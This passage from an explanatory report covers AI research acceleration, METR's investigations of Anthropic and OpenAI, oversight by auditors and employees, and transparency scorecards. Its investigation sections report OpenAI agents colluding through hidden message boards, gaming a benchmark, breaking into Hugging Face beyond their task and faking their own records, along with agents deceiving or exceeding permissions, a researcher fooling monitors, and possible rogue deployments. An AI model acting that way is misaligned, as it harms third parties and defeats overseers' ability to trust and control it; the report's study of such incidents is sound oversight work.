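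Converting the 26% share into a speedup requires further assumptions. If that work used to take 26% of people's working time, and Claude now did it instantly while people did the rest no faster than before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if supervision takes up much of the time saved. The share also depends on what the company counts. An hour spent choosing the next model's design matters more than an hour spent tidying data, and Claude could lead most of the tidying before it led any of the design work.

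Even so, a company that measures the same share in the same way every few months gives outsiders a useful trend. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Extrapolating from a short record is unreliable, especially if the hardest tasks are the last to be automated.

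### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These figures all describe inputs to research or particular parts of it. METR instead examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team began on August 12, finished on October 29 and interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees, with a workload that would have kept roughly 2.5 staff busy full time. The team took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

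Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, measures from both main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). However, METR could not freely explore Anthropic's systems or use its unreleased models without restriction (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

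METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. As the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, the index uses item response theory, a method from exam design that places models and tests on a single scale. In a common version of the method, the score to expect from a model of ability *θ* on a benchmark of difficulty *d* is

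$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

where *a* reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting this to many models and benchmarks at once allows researchers to compare two models that have never taken the same test. That helps when models keep reaching the top of the old benchmarks, although METR warned that even Anthropic's current set was filling up.

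Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers statistical noise but not METR's analytical choices, and reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading.

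Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument is much harder to make when the graph includes the company's unreleased models. People outside the company had been looking at the same index without the most recent points, so they could reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

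At the speeds in METR's estimate, a step that used to take 12 months would take 6 months if work is twice as fast, 4 if it is three times as fast, and about 9 if it is 1.3 times as fast. Forecasters who extrapolate from 2024 and early 2025 should shorten their forecasts accordingly, but those who use a trend from the past year have already included the faster pace and would count it twice if they adjusted again. These conversions assume that the speed stays constant. If it increases further, even these shorter times would be too long, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

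METR's investigators had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These low expectations give some reason to trust the central result. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. Doubling the pace on tasks with clear answers also does not necessarily mean doubling it on messier work.

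### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it was much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice. METR thought other factors had contributed in late 2025, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life".

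Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than 50% of that acceleration. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli credits the resulting progress to the chips. Under Greenblatt's rule, if AI made research labour four times as productive and nothing else changed, progress would be 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadrupled its computing power for experiments, progress would be four times as fast.

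Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. The company might not have bought the extra chips without AI, so one could fairly attribute the chips' effect to either the chips or AI. But if Tadepalli is right, limiting the computing power that companies use for experiments would slow progress considerably, even if their AI systems kept getting better at research. Companies could help settle the question by disclosing how much of their computing power goes to experiments rather than to final training runs and customers.

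METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR reached a conclusion. This was a missed opportunity for outside confirmation of compute allocation, which Anthropic had proposed in September as one of its three public measures.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. It had seen key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe any of them publicly. Some redactions were hard to explain without revealing what they covered.

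Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could speed up other developers, is plausible for most of that list. A rival that learned how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and where, would know which ideas to look for. But readers lose the most from the missing analysis of bottlenecks, because whether AI research will keep accelerating depends largely on what might hold it back. METR says it found no clear obstacle, but the public can't see the evidence it considered.

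METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing everything would therefore not have removed the uncertainty, but other researchers could have argued for a different interpretation. METR also disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. It might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that second conflict reviewed the person's work.

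### The August risk report

METR used the same access to review what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then, a possibility the company had not disclosed to the public.

The public version of the report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

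The public sentence was defensible as a description of Anthropic's best guess, but it made a close call look like a clear no, at the number where the company's own framework requires it to treat the risk more seriously. Nobody can measure research acceleration well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's own estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Companies that use a threshold like this should publish the range and say how likely they think it is that they have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's framework that the company appeared to have crossed it already.

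### Kaplan's proposal for what to measure

In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published how the pretraining loss of the company's models had fallen since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

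Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports the idea of shared measures but thinks that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets them out with examples. The most basic is that loss misses everything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. The following models show how far the two can diverge, with capability measured on Anthropic's index:

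| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, so a limit based on loss would have stopped it first, even though o3 was considerably more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

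Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. The loss figures are not directly comparable anyway, because each company measures them with its own code. Outsiders can only compare how steeply the curves fall.

The last drawback is that a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Chips are too valuable to leave idle, so limiting one kind of work tends to increase another. OpenAI's September figures offer some support for this. After the company restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but the amount going to its other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

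Kaplan would instead combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and other companies. The last measure is the closest to what governments need for planning, but it is also the one for which the companies are furthest from a common method. OpenAI counts agent hours and Anthropic estimates the share of research that Claude leads, so nobody can currently tell from their published figures which company is speeding up faster.

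## Outside investigators and employees as checks on company statements

OpenAI's count of agent hours and Anthropic's 26% both come from internal records that the public can't see. Only a company's employees and any outside investigators it lets in can compare such figures with the records. Investigators can publish what they find, within limits they have agreed with the company. Employees often see more, but they risk their jobs by talking about it.

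### From access agreement to published text

Investigators and companies first negotiate which questions an investigation will cover, what evidence the investigators will see and what they may publish. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements for its first industry-wide assessment. The scope can still shrink later, as when Anthropic dropped the computing-power questions from METR's autumn assessment.

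The investigators then study the evidence, often at the company's offices. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for what the organisation learns. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models earlier this year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

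The investigators then usually write a private report, and the company decides what they can make public. The company's power over publication varies. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report. When METR investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but kept the right to redact any other non-public information. OpenAI had no explicit veto, but it could have removed most of the findings because nearly all the evidence was non-public.

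METR tells readers about redactions in a statement at the top of the published report. For the Hugging Face investigation, it wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text said so. If a company insisted on hiding something important, METR could change that statement to warn readers without revealing the secret. This is a useful safeguard, but it depends on METR being willing to embarrass a company whose cooperation it will need again.

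Donors fund METR, which has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. METR can't pay salaries with these credits, but it could not have analysed the data in time without them.

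METR depends on the companies more for access than for money. It did 12 of the 15 model evaluations listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Investigators cannot download an unreleased American model, so they need its developer to give them access. METR admitted that, while it was negotiating redactions with OpenAI, worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgement calls, but it stood by its conclusions.

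### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on May 19, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish, according to METR's announcement, reposted by backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

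METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies in February and March could deliberately cause harm there. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence on the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

To assess what AI agents could do, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

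To assess agents' motives, METR relied largely on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

To assess whether a misbehaving model would have the opportunity to act, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. A real model would have found this harder, because current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and monitors can read that reasoning. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes.

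METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

No single company could have produced this report, because each knows only about its own incidents. The report also covers a period of time rather than a product launch, so it includes models that the companies had no plans to sell. But it describes the industry as a whole and does not rank the four companies, so customers and regulators cannot learn from it which one has the weakest monitoring.

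### Six days at OpenAI

Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On July 28, METR published a proposal for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes. The next day, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to do so.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they published on August 26, 2026.

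The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag" as proof. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but they found they could leave messages for each other in the system they used to install software. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running that check, and the agents could have handed in the flags.

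The agreement covered seven questions. OpenAI had asked for the last one, and the others resembled questions in METR's July proposal.

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber safeguards off |
| What were their instructions? | To exploit the target using only the specified flaw |
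| What happened, in order? | Agents set up the main message board on July 8, found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and broke in on July 11; many runs ended early on July 12 |
| What was their reasoning? | They knew the attack was outside their task, but wanted to help the group's research into cheating |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | At least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% faked some entries, all in small tests |
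| Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes: an estimated 30–40% of its tasks were impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat |

The investigators got better evidence as the investigation went on. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. With the extra access, they corrected some mistakes. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to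 many of the others.

METR also tested whether it had a complete record. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts behind a fifth of the messages, about 20 searches would have failed. METR concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is decent evidence that OpenAI did not withhold much. However, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so METR could not have noticed anything missing from both.

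A bigger weakness was that three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the action. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie.

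The investigators could not run the internal model either. OpenAI had deactivated it and told them that its own researchers could not use it. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would do something worse in different circumstances. METR's proposal had called for such testing, but the agreement excluded it.

The agreement also left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI had the most to lose on some of these questions. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, mentions media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to incidents like this. METR's investigation could neither confirm nor refute these reports.

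A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that METR's work was not independent because OpenAI had editorial control. OpenAI did have that control, but the published text includes much that a company would prefer to keep quiet, including hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another business and faking their own records. OpenAI published its own account the same day, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which states that the company had also engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not see this account before publication and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026) covered both reports for *Fortune* in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, under a headline offering a list of what OpenAI still had not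 disclosed.

Unlike METR, congressional committees can subpoena documents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. At a hearing on September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had actually observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents.

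### Evidence first, or audits now

In September, a month after the Hugging Face investigation, Cotra argued in a personal essay that people were talking too much about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs precise claims, but companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to check, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. An auditor could therefore confirm everything a company had said and still miss the main danger. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

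Cotra therefore wants investigators to work more like scientists, coming up with hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Companies should publish much more of their own evidence too. She gives three reasons for doing this in public:

- Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they have struggled to share privately.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from moving fast, so they would probably accept a slower pace in exchange for more safety.
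- Readers could judge the investigators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the work was any good, and a company can choose an evaluator that will go easy on it.

Cotra concedes that full transparency is impossible because investigators have limited time and companies will redact trade secrets. For the Hugging Face report, METR published its methods but not its code or the prompts it gave the AI systems that did the analysis. Outside scientists also have to trust that the investigators are not lying. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the Hugging Face findings about as well as she can. That seems generous, because the private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public one. METR had to paraphrase some of the rest.

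There is still a good case for starting audits now, because some company commitments are already specific enough to check. An auditor with a list of the systems that were supposed to have bioweapon filters could have found the contractor chats that Anthropic left unfiltered, without any advance in the science of alignment. Auditors could likewise check whether anyone monitors agents with access to sensitive resources, or how much computing power a safety team received. And if AI research is accelerating as fast as METR believes, models may become dangerous before scientists agree on how to measure the danger.

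AI companies say they support outside evaluation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Amodei wants outside teams with "employee-like access" to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, and that OpenAI backs a bill that would require outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without measurement standards, a way to report failed checks, and rules that force companies to fix the problems. Bogen warned that evaluation could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise".

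Cotra also considers auditing valuable, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Companies could have auditors check their specific promises while investigators work on the harder questions. But the public could mistake a clean audit of a few narrow promises for proof that a company is safe.

### The 31 December deadline

On December 3, the White House task force on AI, known as the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer Weekly, December 4, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to the deadline. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

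The accord that set the deadline is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the other commitments. By the end of December, each company will also set up an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

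The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are standards to audit against, and each company will write its own standards. This is roughly the problem Cotra described. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments covers publishing the auditors' findings, so a company could meet every deadline without the public learning anything about its models.

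It is also unclear who will do the work. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, so a company that wants to pay an auditor will probably have to look elsewhere. METR wrote in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim to have audited anyone. Some evaluators also face political opposition. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked them for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. An ordinary accounting or security firm would avoid that criticism but might know much less about how AI models misbehave.

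### What employees may say

Employees can see what their company is doing without an access agreement, but until 2024 OpenAI made it expensive for its staff to criticise it after leaving. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to disparage it or mention that the agreements existed. Staff who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which in some cases made up most of their wealth. Altman apologised afterwards, and OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from their agreements. The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* followed within weeks.

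Daniel Kokotajlo, who made forecasts about AI at OpenAI, had refused to sign. He told senators that he resigned partly so he could speak more freely (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing some employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. If the employee shows that a report contributed to being fired, the company must prove that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

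This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it could leave out an engineer on another team who finds a problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and an employee who finds a smaller problem may struggle to show that it could lead to harm on that scale.

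The act also requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors. Some companies already had something similar. In 2024 OpenAI published a policy for raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline. That year Anthropic promised in its safety framework that staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework, and that it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public.

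Internal channels are most useful for alerting executives to a problem, and much less useful when executives already know about it and have decided to keep quiet, as reportedly happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### What came out in 2026

On September 4, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a line saying that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier but "kept it under wraps". METR had published its Hugging Face report nine days before the Reuters story. OpenAI researchers had told METR's investigators that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, but the German incident fell outside the dates OpenAI had set for the investigators. Irwin also mentions OpenAI employees who were "deeply concerned" about GPT-6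 Astra, which was released that week and was harder to monitor than earlier models.

Some current and former employees have issued warnings under their own names. Dan Selsam, a prominent capabilities researcher at OpenAI, published a statement on AI risk that Kokotajlo quoted to the Senate. The Washington Examiner reported that a former Anthropic researcher had warned publicly that the leading companies knew AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". These statements are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but outsiders can't check them as they could a leaked log or test result.

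Employees who speak up may still lose their jobs. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in early October, and that one of them attributed it to "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". This is one side's account, but whatever the reason for the firings, colleagues considering raising a concern would have noticed them.

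The largest public statement by employees was much safer to sign. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

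The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so this was not a protest by employees against management. By contrast, *A Right to Warn*, which criticised the companies directly, had only thirteen signatories.

The statement is useful mainly as a check on the companies' forecasts. A chief executive who predicts rapid progress may be trying to impress investors, but hundreds of engineers at rival companies who ask for help slowing it down are less likely to have that motive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment.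 Neither gave internal figures to support these views.

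## Transparency scorecards and what they found

Most outsiders have to judge an AI company by what it publishes. Several research groups score companies on these publications, which makes it easier to compare companies and to notice when one starts publishing less.

The scorecards measure different things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual project based at Stanford, examines what 13 companies disclose about how they build, test and distribute their main AI model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety more broadly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents, which are products that use tools such as a web browser to complete tasks with little supervision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues,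 2025), produced for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, grades 12 companies' frameworks.

| Scorers | Items | Who decides | How the items combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 100 yes-or-no indicators | Two team members for each answer | One point each |
| Future of Life Institute | 37 indicators in six domains | Seven outside experts | Experts choose the weights; domains count equally |
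| Staufer and colleagues | 45 fields per agent | Seven of the researchers | No overall grade |
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 criteria in four areas | Two researchers and two reviewers | Fixed weights; areas count equally |

### From documents to a grade

Scorers choose the indicators, and a small change in wording can lower companies' scores. Wan and colleagues used to award a point for any clear description of what a model could do, even one as general as "text generation". In 2025 they required companies to list the abilities they had specifically trained the model for, and only seven of the 13 did.

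To collect evidence, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven agreed, half as many as the year before. The team compiled reports on six others from public sources, and the remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score. The team also had an AI agent research the same six companies. On average, it found material that people had overlooked on 13 indicators per company and missed material they had found on eight. The team combined the two sets of findings, but a zero can still mean that the team missed a disclosure.

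Companies can usually see their draft scores and contest them. In the Stanford index, these objections raised the average score by almost ten points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. The final gap between Anthropic (46) and Google (41) was five points, so a company's rank depends partly on how much effort its staff put into replying.

Finally, the scorers decide how much each indicator counts. In the Stanford index, naming the company that supplies the computing power counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests. Stelling and colleagues use a seven-step scale from 0% to 100% and give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". The Future of Life Institute's experts use their own judgement within each domain. If an expert weighted the indicators within a domain evenly, each of the four on existential safety would count 2.5 times as much as each of the ten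 on information sharing.

### Low scores and weaker promises

"The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index" (Wan et al.) gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models.

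The researchers summarised these results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), but the fall in the average is weaker evidence of decline than that title suggests. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index, and all four did badly. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, which removes roughly half of the fall. (The 2024 average also included some companies that later dropped out.)

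Individual companies show clearer signs of decline. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released its Llama 4 model without a technical report. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, most of them professors, gave no company more than a C+ overall in July 2026. These are the overall results, on a scale where an A is 4.0, and four of the six domain grades:

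| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D |
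| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Anthropic had once committed to pausing even if its competitors did not, but now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what they do. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. When safeguards depend on rivals' behaviour, one company's lapse can give others a reason to relax theirs. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

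Stelling and colleagues noticed similar slippage at xAI. The company's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published in August, left out the thresholds.

The frameworks scored from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues borrowed their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them, so low scores were likely. But they calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best existing framework on each criterion. All twelve frameworks scored zero on whether the company promises not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

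Companies disclose even less about agents. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study they count only two, so what qualifies is partly a matter of judgement. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. A system card for the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it does. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, but only four of those disclosed any safety tests of the agent itself. The index covers only public products, so it leaves out internal agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

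### Why Anthropic gets a B+ and a 46

Anthropic's B+ for information sharing is the highest grade the Future of Life Institute gave any company in any domain. The company's score of 46 out of 100 in the Stanford index looks much worse, mostly because the two scorecards use different indicators.

The Stanford index has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, including 20 on training data and nine on computing power and its environmental effects. Anthropic met only three of these, but it met 43 (65%) of the other 66. None of the institute's ten information-sharing indicators covers training data, computing power or energy. Two of them cover system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and published descriptions of how the model should behave, which are among Anthropic's strengths.

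Some of the institute's other indicators in this domain have little to do with disclosure. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could be completely open about its work and still disagree with that call. The Stanford score is more useful to someone who cares about copyright or energy use, while the institute's grade is more relevant to catastrophic risk.

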